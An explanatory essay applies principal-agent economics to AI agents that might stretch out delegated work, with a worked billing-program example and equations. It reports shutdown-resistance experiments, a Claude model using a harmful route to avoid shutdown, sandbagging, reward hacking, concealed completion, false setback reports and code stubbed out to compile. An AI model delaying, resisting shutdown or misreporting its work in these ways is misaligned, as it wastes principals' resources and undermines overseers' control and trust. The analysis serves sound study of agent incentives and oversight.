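# Strategic delay by delegated AI agents and the effect of deadlines

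## Delegated work and what counts as strategic delay

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies delegated work, in which a principal gives a task to an agent. The two do not want exactly the same thing, and the principal cannot observe everything the agent does, so the agent has some freedom to act in its own interest. Economists call this freedom moral hazard. It affects how long the work takes as well as its cost and quality, because an agent that gains from staying on the job may take longer than it needs to.

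*Dynamic Moral Hazard and Stopping* (Mason and Välimäki, 2011), a working paper that later appeared as *Getting It Done* (2015), starts with standard examples from ordinary business: recruiters and estate agents. An estate agent usually earns a fee only when the house sells, and the seller cannot tell how hard the estate agent is trying in the meantime.

The agent may now also be a piece of software. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that plans its own steps, runs tools and works through a task without a person directing each move. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the principal-agent problem to such systems. They list the features of a task that bear on how to delegate it, among them its expected duration, its cost in computation and the difficulty of checking the result. Duration has become a practical matter, since Sumner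 (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a software translation that occupied Anthropic's Claude for 11 days. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, the program in question.)

### One task and its vocabulary

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to rewrite its billing program in a newer programming language. The company expects the work to take several days, allows six days of running time, and will treat the job as finished when the new program passes every test the old one passes. The company is the principal and the AI is the agent.

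The company can see the bill for computation and test the finished program, but it cannot easily see how much of each hour the agent spends on work that brings completion closer. This is the problem of hidden effort. The agent may leave a full log, but on a large project the log is hard to use. Sumner's project produced 6,502 saved changes and more than a million new lines of code, and he relied largely on automated tests and other instances of Claude to check them.

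Delegated work also involves hidden information. Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in slides for *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, describe projects in which anyone can verify the final product, such as a habitable building or a working program, but only the contractor observes progress before completion. So on the third day, the company does not know whether the agent is half done, nearly done, or back near the start because two software packages were incompatible.

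Even a diligent agent cannot choose its finishing time exactly. Mason and Välimäki therefore use a completion rate, the chance per unit of time that the agent finishes a task still open. In their model, an agent that exerts effort *a* over a short interval of length Δ completes the project with probability *a*Δ, so more effort means a higher rate. If full effort on the billing program gives a constant completion rate of 0.5 per day, the agent needs two days on average, but the task is still open after six days in about 5 per cent of cases (e⁻³). At half the effort, the average is four days, and the task is still open after six in about 22 per cent of cases (e⁻¹·⁵).

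Two quantities describe what the agent gains from the work. The completion payment, *w*, is what it gains by finishing, which may be money, reward in training, or a goal achieved. The continuation benefit, *b*, is what it gains per unit of time while the task stays open. A consultant who bills by the day has a large *b*. Whether an AI agent gains anything from keeping a task open is a separate question.

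Both quantities enter the continuation value, *W*, which is the total the agent expects from now on if it does not finish at this moment. *W* includes the benefit the agent receives while the work continues and the chance of earning *w* later, minus the cost of future effort. Finishing now therefore gains the agent only *w* − *W*. Even in Mason and Välimäki's model, which has no continuation benefit, the agent holds back somewhat because it can try again tomorrow if it fails today. A positive *b* raises *W* and makes the agent hold back more.

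In principle, the company could remove the problem by selling the project to the agent, which would then own the result and bear the whole loss from any delay. Mason and Välimäki rule this out by assuming limited liability, meaning that the agent cannot make payments to the principal and so can lose no more than its future gains. An AI agent that owns nothing fits this assumption closely. The heaviest penalty the company can impose within the task is to end it, in which case the agent loses only *W*.

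A hard deadline ends the task on a set date, whatever the agent has reported. After a soft deadline, the task may continue, depending on reports, results or chance. The company's six-day limit is hard only if the company will stop on the sixth day. If 98 per cent of the tests pass by then, stopping would throw away most of a working program, and the agent can foresee this on the first day. In economics, commitment is the principal's ability to bind itself now to what it will do later. *Project design with limited commitment and teams* (Georgiadis, Lippman and Tang, 2014) shows that a manager with limited commitment power has an incentive to extend the project as it progresses.

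### Three conditions

Strategic delay means finishing a task, or reporting its completion, later than the agent could, because the agent gains from the extra time. A case has to meet three conditions:

1. The agent could have finished or reported sooner, with the tools and knowledge it had and at the same quality.
2. The agent gains from not doing so.
3. The gain explains the delay. Without it, the agent would have finished or reported sooner.

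The first condition compares when the agent finished with when it could have finished, regardless of the deadline. An agent may miss its deadline despite working as fast as it could, or meet it exactly despite having been ready days earlier. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2020) point out in *Hidden inefficiency* that projects delivered "on time" rarely arouse suspicion because organisations count them as successes, even when the planner inflated the schedule and then slowed down to fill it.

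The third condition, that the gain explains the delay, is the hardest to establish. A builder who charges by the day gains from a week of rain, but the rain explains the delay. If training rewarded long runs and an AI agent came to work slowly as a result, the gain does explain the slowness, and the condition is met even if the agent's written reasoning shows no intention to stall.

### Delays of other kinds

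Unavoidable slowness fails the first condition, as Sumner's project shows. The agents saved 695 changes in their peak hour, but only 3 in an hour later that day. Sumner attributes the uneven pace to his own oversight, because he had left the rented server's disk speed at its default setting. A single slow search command could freeze reading and writing for minutes, so the agents could not have gone faster on that machine.

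Procrastination looks more like strategic delay, since the person could start earlier and does not. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, trace it to present bias, a tendency to give the present moment extra weight over all future ones. They multiply everything in the future by a factor β, which is less than 1 for a present-biased person. Their example is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. If β is 0.8 and there is no other discounting, the two options count as 5.6 and 6.4 hours in February, so the person chooses 1 April. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so the person puts the work off. People whom O'Donoghue and Rabin call naive believe each time that they will do the work tomorrow and may keep postponing it, while sophisticated people foresee their own present bias and act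 sooner.

Procrastinators lose from delay by their own long-run standards, which distinguishes them from strategic delayers. A procrastinator who knows about this weakness may want a binding deadline, and O'Donoghue and Rabin treat demand for such commitment devices as evidence of that self-awareness, which they call sophistication. An agent that delays for gain has no reason to want a binding deadline.

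The difference matters to the principal too. In *Incentives for procrastinators* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin study a task whose cost to the agent varies randomly from period to period. If only the agent knows what costs to expect, the principal can still get agents with consistent preferences to time the task efficiently, but often can't get procrastinators to do so.

In that model, it is sometimes efficient to wait until the cost of doing the job falls. Such a delay serves the principal as well as the agent. The AI agent with the billing program might hold back a large test run until computing is cheaper at night, or until a colleague has delivered a component the program needs. *Wait a Moment!*, a study that draws on interviews with people in a range of occupations, classifies workplace delays by whether they are rational or irrational and whether they are meant to serve the organisation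 or oneself. Strategic delay falls into the rational and self-serving category.

Psychologists use "strategic delay" in another sense. Klingsieck (2013), in *Procrastination*, uses it for functional forms of delay, which benefit the person delaying. *Academic procrastinators, strategic delayers and something betwixt and between* follows that usage and reserves "procrastination" for putting off something necessary or important despite expecting to be worse off. Neither definition involves a principal, so neither specifies who is harmed by the delay.

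Deliberately poor performance also differs from strategic delay, because an agent can underperform on purpose and finish quickly, or delay strategically and still hand in perfect work. The two overlap when an agent deliberately leaves a test failing so that the task stays open. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which frontier language models performed below their ability on capability and safety tests in controlled settings, but also hold that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda.

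### Four forms

The simplest form of strategic delay is low effort. The agent works on the billing program at half its capacity, the completion rate falls, and the company cannot distinguish the result from bad luck.

The other forms rely on hidden information. In concealed completion, which has its own economic models, the agent finishes on the third day but reports on the sixth. False reports of setbacks explain time the agent did not spend working. According to the published version of *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), a contractor can hide shirking by claiming setbacks that never happened or by delaying the report of real ones. The second method is easy to overlook because only the date of the setback is false.

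An agent can pad its estimate before the work starts, for example by saying that the billing program will take six days when it expects to need three. Padding does not itself delay the work, but it lets the agent delay later through low effort or silence. Lorko and colleagues expect padding wherever the same party estimates a job and carries it out, as when a contractor's own schedule becomes binding under a fixed-price contract.

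### Three cases

Suppose an agent's new billing program passes every test on the third day, and the agent spends a fourth day looking for errors that the tests do not cover. If the company asked for this, or would have asked if it had thought of it, the work was not finished and the first condition is not met. Extra checking was useful when Sumner ordered at least two separate reviewers for each change. The reviewers found faults in code that had compiled successfully, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

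If the agent runs the same tests on the same code ten times, however, the company learns very little from the repeated runs. Even then, the agent may be too cautious, for example because training punished errors heavily and long runs hardly at all. The company loses a day either way, but a cautious agent repeats the tests to avoid errors rather than to gain time.

An agent stuck in a loop applies a fix, sees the test fail, and applies much the same fix again for two days. This is honest slowness, even if it is expensive, because the agent does not know how to finish sooner. Something similar happened early in Sumner's project, where agents working side by side kept issuing commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Changing their instructions fixed the problem.

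However, an agent may recognise that it is stuck and keep working without telling the company, which could have solved the problem in an hour. The agent then resembles Feng and colleagues' contractor, who delays reporting a real setback. If it stays silent because it benefits from continuing to run, it meets all three conditions.

Suppose the program passes on the third day, but the agent does not report this until the sixth. The first condition clearly holds, but the other two may not. The company may have asked for a report only at the end of the period, or the message may have failed to send. If the agent gains from the three-day delay and would otherwise have reported at once, this is concealed completion.

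The company should not respond by rewarding every early claim, because agents also make the opposite mistake. When Sumner told Claude to get all parts of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which brought the code closer to compiling but didn't help it work.

### Evidence that would separate them

Finishing times alone rarely show whether an agent delayed strategically. A better method is to vary the agent's gain from delay while holding the task and the quality of the output fixed. Lorko and colleagues did this in a laboratory with 116 people. Each participant estimated how long it would take to work through five tables of 100 cells, ticking every letter S among the figure 5s, and then did the work. The software accepted a table only when every cell was right, so everyone delivered the same quality. Participants earned 20 Australian dollars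 for an exact estimate and 10 cents less for every second of error in either direction. Each participant worked some rounds under this scheme and others in which they also earned money for speed.

When participants were not paid for speed, their estimates were about 51 seconds higher and the work took about 24 seconds longer, on a task of roughly five to six minutes. The last table alone took about 15 seconds longer, and participants checked the elapsed time about two more times while working on it. Differences in ability cannot explain this, because the comparison is within the same person, and extra care cannot explain it either, because the output was identical. The slow last table and the clock checks are what one would expect if people were waiting to reach their own estimate. However, the stakes were small, and participants gained from hitting an estimate rather than from each further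 minute on the job.

The design carries over to the billing program. The company, or a researcher, could run the same AI agent many times from the same starting point, with the same tests to pass, in one setting where longer operation brings the agent something and in another where it does not. A difference in finishing time would then point to strategic delay. The three cases also call for evidence of their own:

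- For the silent agent, the time at which a version first passed all the tests, set against the time of the report.
- For the agent that runs extra checks, whether those checks could have changed what it delivered.
- For the looping agent, what happens when someone supplies the missing fix. An agent that was really stuck finishes soon afterwards.

A burst of work just before the deadline does not prove strategic delay. In *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, Külpmann (2025) models a team that does not know how much effort its project needs. The burden of effort rises with its square, so the members do better to spread the work evenly. As time passes without success, they still want to put in about the same total effort over fewer remaining days, so they work faster. This rush occurs both when members do what is best for the whole team and when they act in their own interest.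 In an earlier version, *Procrastination and Projects*, Külpmann (2015) called the same effect procrastination and noted that it arises even for a person working alone.

The other is a single overrun. At the completion rates given above, an agent working at half effort is about four and a half times as likely as one working at full effort to leave a billing program unfinished after six days. But if only one agent in ten works at half effort, two out of three such overruns still come from agents working at full effort.

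## When an AI agent benefits from continued operation

Strategic delay requires that someone gain from it. A builder who charges by the day decides how fast to work and also receives the money. With an AI agent, it is less clear who gains. The company with the billing program deals with a language model, the habits the model acquired in training, and a provider that runs the model and sends the bill. Any or none of these might gain from the delay.

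The model itself would benefit from continuing if it preferred an open task to a finished one. Training could also produce slow work without any such preference. If longer runs earned more reward in training, the agent's policy (the rule that selects its next action based on what has happened so far) will tend towards long runs. The provider benefits from longer runs if it bills by the hour or by the token (the short unit of text that a language model reads and writes) and charges more than the extra work costs it.

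According to a well-known argument, nearly every agent with a goal has a reason to keep running, which seems to settle the question for the model.

### The argument for staying in operation

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, quotes a short version from the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent acts to achieve some goal.
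2. The agent has not yet achieved the goal, and will get further with it by running than by shutting down.
3. The agent can foresee the shutdown and can make it less likely.
4. Nothing else that matters to the agent, such as following instructions, outweighs the gain.

The agent will therefore act to make the shutdown less likely. It does not need a survival instinct to do so. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the self-preserving behaviour seen in recent experiments to systems pursuing goals when they have tools and some awareness of their situation. The agent also does not need desires in the human sense, since Thornley's results cover any system that acts as if it had preferences.

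Thornley proves three theorems that make the argument exact. They concern an agent whose shutdown button someone may be about to press. The agent can leave the button alone, lower the chance of a press by trying to prevent one, or raise it by trying to cause one. Thornley places six conditions on the agent. Several are standard in decision theory: its preferences are transitive, they do not depend on which other options are available, and it prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better. It also thinks at least one step ahead. The condition most open to dispute is that the agent does not care about interfering with the button in itself, only about what happens afterwards. According to the First Theorem, an agent that meets all six conditions and prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it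 will reliably try to cause one.

An agent with no preference either way would escape this result, but the Second Theorem makes such indifference unlikely in a useful agent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in each run and prefers more facts to fewer when comparing runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are transitive, independent of the other options and complete (meaning that it can rank any two outcomes), it will prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of these pairs.

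The Third Theorem concerns patience, which here means accepting less now to get more later. A reasonably patient fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it will have to shut down at the second step unless it spends the first step preventing this, it will give up the 50 facts to find the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice to avoid shutdown. Thornley finds this worrying because patience is also part of what makes an agent useful. A developer could train an impatient agent by giving less reward for facts discovered late, but any remaining patience would leave the agent willing to give up something to avoid shutdown.

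In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) directs most of his objections at the premise that nothing outweighs the gain from continued operation. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. A shutdown request also gives the agent new information, because people tend to ask for a shutdown when something is going wrong. An agent that would otherwise rather keep running may therefore prefer to stop once someone has asked. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

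Thornley accepts that developers can train an agent to avoid interfering with the shutdown button. But he doubts they could ever be confident that the aversion was general and strong enough, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training. He and Thorstad therefore differ mainly over how well respect for instructions carries over to new situations. Thorstad is concerned with catastrophes, where the stakes make an agent's refusal to stop hard to explain. When the agent is working on a billing program, a request to stop carries less weight, and the agent has less reason to read it as a warning.

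### Finishing a task and keeping it open

Even if every premise of the argument holds, it does not follow that an agent will work slowly. Suppose the AI agent could finish the billing program on the third day, and that completion is worth 100 to it whenever it happens. If the company shut it down that morning, the agent would lose the 100, so it has a reason to avoid the shutdown. It has no reason to wait until the sixth day, because completion would still be worth 100 and the work might be interrupted before then. Patience makes the agent willing to give things up to reach completion, but does not make later completion more valuable.

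The result changes if the agent also gains 5 for each further day the task stays open. The original result returns if the agent instead gains 5 for each day it runs, on any task, and the company has more work waiting. The table shows the agent's total gain by the end of the sixth day.

| What the agent gains | Finishes on day 3 | Finishes on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on completion | 100 | 100 |
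| 100 on completion, and 5 for each further day the task stays open | 100 | 115 |
| 100 on completion, and 5 for each further day it runs, on this task or the next | 115 | 115 |

Only a benefit that stops at completion gives the agent a reason to stretch the task. The continuation benefit *b* must therefore be the agent's daily gain while the task is open minus its daily gain after finishing. The agent in Mason and Välimäki's model has no such benefit and holds back only to save effort.

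An agent can benefit from continued operation if it has a goal wider than its task. Thornley's fact-finder never finishes, because each step offers more facts. If the company lets such an agent read its archives only until it completes the billing program, completing the program stops the agent from collecting more facts there. The argument for staying in operation therefore leads to strategic delay only if we also assume that the agent has a goal the task does not satisfy, and that completing the task takes away its means of pursuing that goal.

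### What the shutdown tests can detect

Experiments on shutdown mostly test whether models try to avoid interruption. In the most extensive one, which Thorstad describes in detail, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems, which each model fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

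Rates of resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the instructions. Thorstad reports that a request to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

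In Anthropic's study of what it calls agentic misalignment, Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The emails also gave it a harmful way to prevent the shutdown, which it used. Some models acted similarly when replacement was the only threat they faced, and warnings in the instructions did not reliably stop them. The replacement-only test is more informative about preferences because the model had no conflicting assignment to protect.

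In 2025 Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a simpler explanation of the Palisade results. They argued that the models had been told both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that it was unclear which instruction took priority. The team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. With the original instructions, the model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. A warning that it must allow a shutdown raised this to 84 per cent. When the instructions also made clear that the shutdown took precedence, and how to comply with it, compliance rose to 100 per cent and stayed there even when the team told the model that a newer one would replace it. The clarified instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini.

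Ambiguity may not be the whole explanation. A model could still have a reason to keep running, because shutting down would stop it from finishing its task, but obey a sufficiently clear instruction because obedience counts for more. The DeepMind team also found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs, so compliance may depend on details of wording that an ordinary user would not think about. On either reading, the benefit of continued operation was being able to finish the assigned task.

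In a further experiment, the same team moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers, so that complying no longer prevented it from finishing the task. All three models complied every time. A model that valued running for its own sake would have had the same reason to resist as before. The result is therefore evidence against a strong preference of that kind, but the experiment might not reveal a weak one, and Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it sometimes suspected a test.

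Palisade's design can detect that a model values completing its task. Anthropic's version with replacement as the only threat could, in principle, detect that a model values continuing to operate for its own sake. Neither can detect a benefit that ends when the task is complete, because neither lets the model choose between finishing early and finishing late. The DeepMind experiment in which the request came after the task was over would also miss it. A researcher could detect this benefit by comparing the agent's finishing times in two settings, one where completion ends the run and one where it brings another task.

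*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control. It rates self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues note were already a generation behind, so newer models may be more or less prone to self-preservation.

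### Preferences that models express

Researchers have also asked models more directly about continued operation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises early questionnaires by Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a greater desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. The same paper has a small model choose between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. It treats KEEP as resembling self-preservation, but warns that the choice does not establish a motive or intention.

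Self-interest is hard to detect in an agent's advice to continue, partly because the advice may be good. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by asking a model about replacing one software system with another. The model is told that it is the system in use and asked whether management should retire it. In some prompts "yes" means replacement, and in others it means retention. The roles are also swapped, so that the model is the proposed replacement. If its advice changes with its role while the performance figures stay the same, the figures cannot explain the difference.

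*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning, or further training on example answers, that makes a model treat its continued operation as worth preserving. Another model then questioned it for up to eight turns about shutdown, replacement or migration, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10. In one conversation, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration and scored 8 for clear advocacy without refusal or deception. Such a model cites losses that include accumulated context and unfinished work. Unfinished work is a reason to complete the task, but if completion erased the accumulated context, that context might be a reason to keep the task open.

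A model could also prefer to leave a conversation, and *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) reports evidence that models sometimes do. The test pauses the conversation and lets the model choose between continuing and moving to a new one with its context cleared. A model that would rather leave has a negative continuation benefit in that conversation, which gives it a reason to finish early, perhaps too early. The paper cautions that models' accounts of their own reasons can be unreliable.

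None of these experiments measures how long a model spends on a task that it could finish. They leave open whether any current model has a continuation benefit of its own and, if so, how large it is.

### Reward for each time step

An AI agent can learn to prolong its work even if the underlying model has no preferences. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more frequent. Suppose a developer gives a small positive reward at every time step, perhaps to encourage a robot to stay upright, and a larger reward for completing the task. Early in training, some episodes, or complete attempts at the task, last longer than others by chance. If the longer episodes collect more reward, training strengthens the actions that prolonged them, and the action that would have ended the episode becomes rarer.

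Let *r* be the reward per step, *w* the reward on completion, and γ (gamma) the discount factor, which is the present value of one unit of reward received a step later. An agent that can finish now compares two totals:

- finishing now: *w*
- waiting one step and then finishing: *r* + γ*w*

An agent that receives a reward *r* for each step it keeps operating does better by waiting than by finishing its task if *r* > (1 − γ)*w*, where *w* is the completion reward and γ is the discount factor. If *w* is 100 and γ is 0.99, waiting is better whenever *r* is above 1. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent never finishes. If *r* is 2, it collects a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, twice what it would get for completing the task at once.

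Patience plays a different role here than in Thornley's theorem. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, loses little by postponing the completion reward, so a very small reward per step can make it wait. With no discounting and a fixed limit on episode length, any positive reward per step makes it finish just before the limit. A negative reward per step makes the agent hurry instead. Thornley's proposal to reward late results less also helps, because it lowers γ and so raises the reward per step needed to cause delay.

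The classic example is an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* and described in 2016. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It never completed the course, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Although the game did not reward playing time directly, circling brought a steady flow of points that crossing the finishing line would have ended.

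More recent work with simple simulated agents gives a less clear-cut case. Cullen and colleagues (2026), who aim to train agents that are indifferent to how long they run, trained agents to collect coins on a small grid where pressing a button lengthens the game. In Thorstad's example of their method, the game lasts two steps and the button adds three more. Standard agents often learn to press it because the extra steps let them collect both coins. They use the added time to do more of what their designer rewards, and they could not have collected both coins sooner, so this is not strategic delay.

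A learned policy might also avoid ending an episode even if training never rewarded longer episodes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training. Under this assumption, in a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those functions favour carrying on if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Thorstad rejects the assumption. He argues that modern models learn general features of situations, so an agent that has learned to respect requests in familiar cases will probably respect similar requests in unfamiliar ones.

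For today's language-model agents, a more likely training mistake is to reward success without penalizing time. Extra steps then have no effect on reward in themselves, so training doesn't discourage them. This can produce an over-cautious agent that keeps rerunning its tests, but not one that delays strategically. Showing that an agent benefits from continued operation would require evidence that its reward in training grew with running time even when the result was no better.

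### Billing by the token

The provider's gain is the easiest to see because it is money. A provider that charges by the token earns more when its agent writes more. Sreenivas and Larson argue in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) that this pricing rewards needless length and "overthinking" of simple problems, and tempts the party doing the work to secretly use a cheaper model.

The provider gains from stretching a task only if the price of a token exceeds the cost of producing it, the client cannot tell useful tokens from padding, and the provider has some influence over how long the agent works, for instance through training or default settings. It also needs spare computing capacity. If its computers are fully booked, padding displaces tokens it could have sold to someone else, so it loses nothing by finishing the task. Under a flat monthly fee the incentive reverses, since each extra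 token adds to the provider's costs but not its revenue.

Sreenivas and Larson's model shows why extra tokens can be worth little to the client. They assume that accuracy rises with the number of tokens and then levels off:

*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀)))

Here *x* is the number of tokens, *x*₀ is the number spent before any correct answers appear, *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *k* is how quickly accuracy approaches *M*. They fitted this curve to small models whose weights anyone can download, using mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions from many disciplines. For Llama 3.2 3B on the mathematics problems, *M* is 82 per cent, *k* is 0.00473 and *x*₀ is 177. The curve gives an accuracy of about 64 per cent at 500 tokens, 80 per cent at 1,000 and just under 82 per cent at 1,500. The last 500 tokens add less than 2 percentage points, but under token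 billing they bring in as much revenue as the previous 500.

Their remedy is to pay the agent a share α (alpha) of the value of the output. In this model, the agent is whoever chooses the language model and pays for its tokens. Its gain is α*q* − *cx*, where *c* is the cost of a token. It stops when one more token would cost more than the agent's share of the improvement, which happens at

*x* = *x*₀ + (1/*k*) ln(α*Mk*/*c*).

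Sreenivas and Larson assign the same Llama model a cost of 0.02, on a scale where one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1. At that cost, an agent that receives half the value stops after about 657 tokens, at 74 per cent accuracy, while an agent that received all of it would continue to about 804 tokens and reach 78 per cent. Paying by result therefore removes the agent's reason to prolong the work, but an agent that receives only part of the value stops too soon.

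The share also affects which model the agent uses. Sreenivas and Larson's equations predict that an agent choosing between Llama 3.2 1B and the more expensive 3B version will switch to the better model at a share of about 0.37. When they had a learning algorithm choose models and token budgets by trial and error over 2,000 rounds, it switched at about 0.41. The predicted and learned switching points were similarly close for most of the other model pairs where the theory predicted a switch.

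These experiments support the contract, assuming the agent maximises its pay. They do not measure whether commercial providers make their agents work longer than necessary, and the claim about overthinking is based only on the incentive. A client could test this by comparing the tokens the same model uses on the same tasks under token billing and under a fixed price.

### Contracts for work that the client can stop

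Sreenivas and Larson's contract pays for one finished result, but many clients use an AI service with no fixed end date and can leave at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) design payments for this situation in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*. They are concerned that a provider might promise a good model and secretly use a cheaper one.

Velasevic and colleagues show that payment by time alone always favours the cheaper model. If the client leaves after *T* steps, the provider receives the same amount whichever model it used, so it keeps more by using the one that costs less. Payment for each success can also favour the cheaper model. A client who stops at the first success pays only once, so the provider chooses whichever model reaches that success at the lower expected cost. In figures the paper takes from a public software-engineering leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61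 per cent of tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 per cent at less than a third of the cost. If attempts succeed independently at those rates, Sonnet needs 2 attempts on average and Opus about 1.6. The client waits longer with Sonnet, but the provider gains from the lower cost, not the wait, so this delay is a side effect of hidden downgrading.

Their own contract pays the provider a fixed sum no matter when the client stops, provided that the successes and failures so far are at least as probable under the promised model as under the cheaper one. With the two Claude models, each failure counts slightly more against the provider than each success counts in its favour, so the provider is paid if there are at least about five successes for every four failures.

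The sum must be large enough to make the better model worth its extra cost. If the client stops after a single task, using Opus raises the provider's chance of payment only from 50% to 61%, because one result is weak evidence of which model produced it. The sum then has to be more than six times the cost of an attempt with Opus. The client also needs enough bargaining power to insist on the contract.

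Velasevic and colleagues' contract removes the provider's gain from billing by time, although they did not design it to stop providers from stretching out work. The payment stays the same however long the service runs, while every further step adds to the provider's costs. A provider whose record currently falls short would still want more time, but would have to use it to produce better results. The contract suits a service that handles many separate tasks better than the billing program, where the company may have nothing to judge until the whole program is done.

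## How a benefit from continuing reduces effort

It is not known whether any current AI agent benefits from keeping a task open. If one does, a short calculation based on Mason and Välimäki's model gives how much more slowly it will work and at what point it will not work at all. In the model, the agent controls only how hard it works, and the principal sees only whether the project is complete.

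### The model without a continuation benefit

At each moment the agent chooses its effort *a*, which is also its completion rate. Effort costs it *c*(*a*) per day, and each extra unit costs more than the one before. The principal cannot observe *a*, so it pays *w* on completion and nothing earlier. Mason and Välimäki explain that only the extra money the agent gets for finishing affects its effort, so a payment it receives either way gives it no reason to finish.

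Over a short interval of length Δ, the agent bears an effort cost of *c*(*a*)Δ. With probability *a*Δ it finishes and receives *w*. Otherwise the task is still open, and the agent still has its continuation value *W*, slightly discounted because time has passed:

*W* = max over *a* of [*a*Δ*w* − *c*(*a*)Δ + e^(−*r*Δ)(1 − *a*Δ)*W*]

Here *r* is the agent's discount rate, and no longer the reward per step. For a very short interval, e^(−*r*Δ) is almost exactly 1 − *r*Δ, and terms containing Δ² are too small to matter. Subtracting *W* from both sides and dividing by Δ leaves

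*rW* = max over *a* of [*a*(*w* − *W*) − *c*(*a*)]

The agent raises its effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. If *c*'(*a*) stands for the cost of that last unit, this happens where

*c*'(*a*) = *w* − *W*

Suppose the cost of effort is *a*²/2, so *c*'(*a*) = *a*, and finishing the billing program gives the agent a payoff of 12. Let *r* be 0.1 per day, so the agent values a gain tomorrow about 10 per cent less than the same gain today. If the agent had only this moment to try, *W* would be zero. The agent would then work at a rate of 12 per day, which would finish the program in two hours on average.

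If the agent can also work tomorrow, the solution is *W* ≈ 10.55. Finishing now gains the agent only 12 − 10.55 = 1.45, so its effort is 1.45 and the program takes 0.69 days on average. The agent will probably earn the 12 soon anyway, and because cost rises with the square of effort, spreading the work out saves it a good deal. Being able to finish tomorrow therefore lowers effort today, even though the agent gets no benefit while the task is open.

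This effect grows with the agent's patience. At a discount rate of 0.01, effort falls to 0.48 and the average duration rises to 2.1 days. The discount rate *r* can also reflect the risk of cancellation. If the company might cancel the task at any time for its own reasons, leaving the agent with nothing, the daily chance of cancellation adds to *r* and the agent works faster.

### Adding a benefit for each day

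What follows extends Mason and Välimäki's model and is not one of their results. If the agent gains *b* per day while the task stays open, the equation becomes

*rW* = max over *a* of [*b* + *a*(*w* − *W*) − *c*(*a*)]

The agent receives *b* whether it works or idles, so the benefit does not enter the choice of effort directly. The condition is still *c*'(*a*) = *w* − *W*. But *b* raises *W*, which shrinks the gain from finishing now. With a cost of *a*²/2, substituting *W* = *w* − *a* gives a quadratic equation whose solution is

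*a* = −*r* + √(*r*² + 2(*rw* − *b*))

In the table, *w* is 12, *r* is 0.1, and there is no deadline. The last column shows how often the task would still be open after six days.

| Benefit per day (*b*) | Effort (*a*) | Average duration | Still open after six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 0.69 days | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.92 days | under 1% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.85 days | 4% |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 2.79 days | 12% |
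| 1.2 | 0 | never finishes | 100% |

At *b* = 1, the agent takes 1.16 days longer on average than it would without the benefit. The payment, the cost of effort and the discount rate are the same in both rows, so the benefit alone accounts for the difference. The delay increases faster at higher values of *b*. The first half-unit of benefit adds less than a quarter of a day, while the step from 1 to 1.1 adds almost a full day.

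An agent that never works still collects *b* every day, and a stream of *b* per day for ever is worth *b*/*r* today. Its continuation value can therefore never fall below *b*/*r*. The agent works only if finishing is worth more than that:

*w* > *b*/*r*

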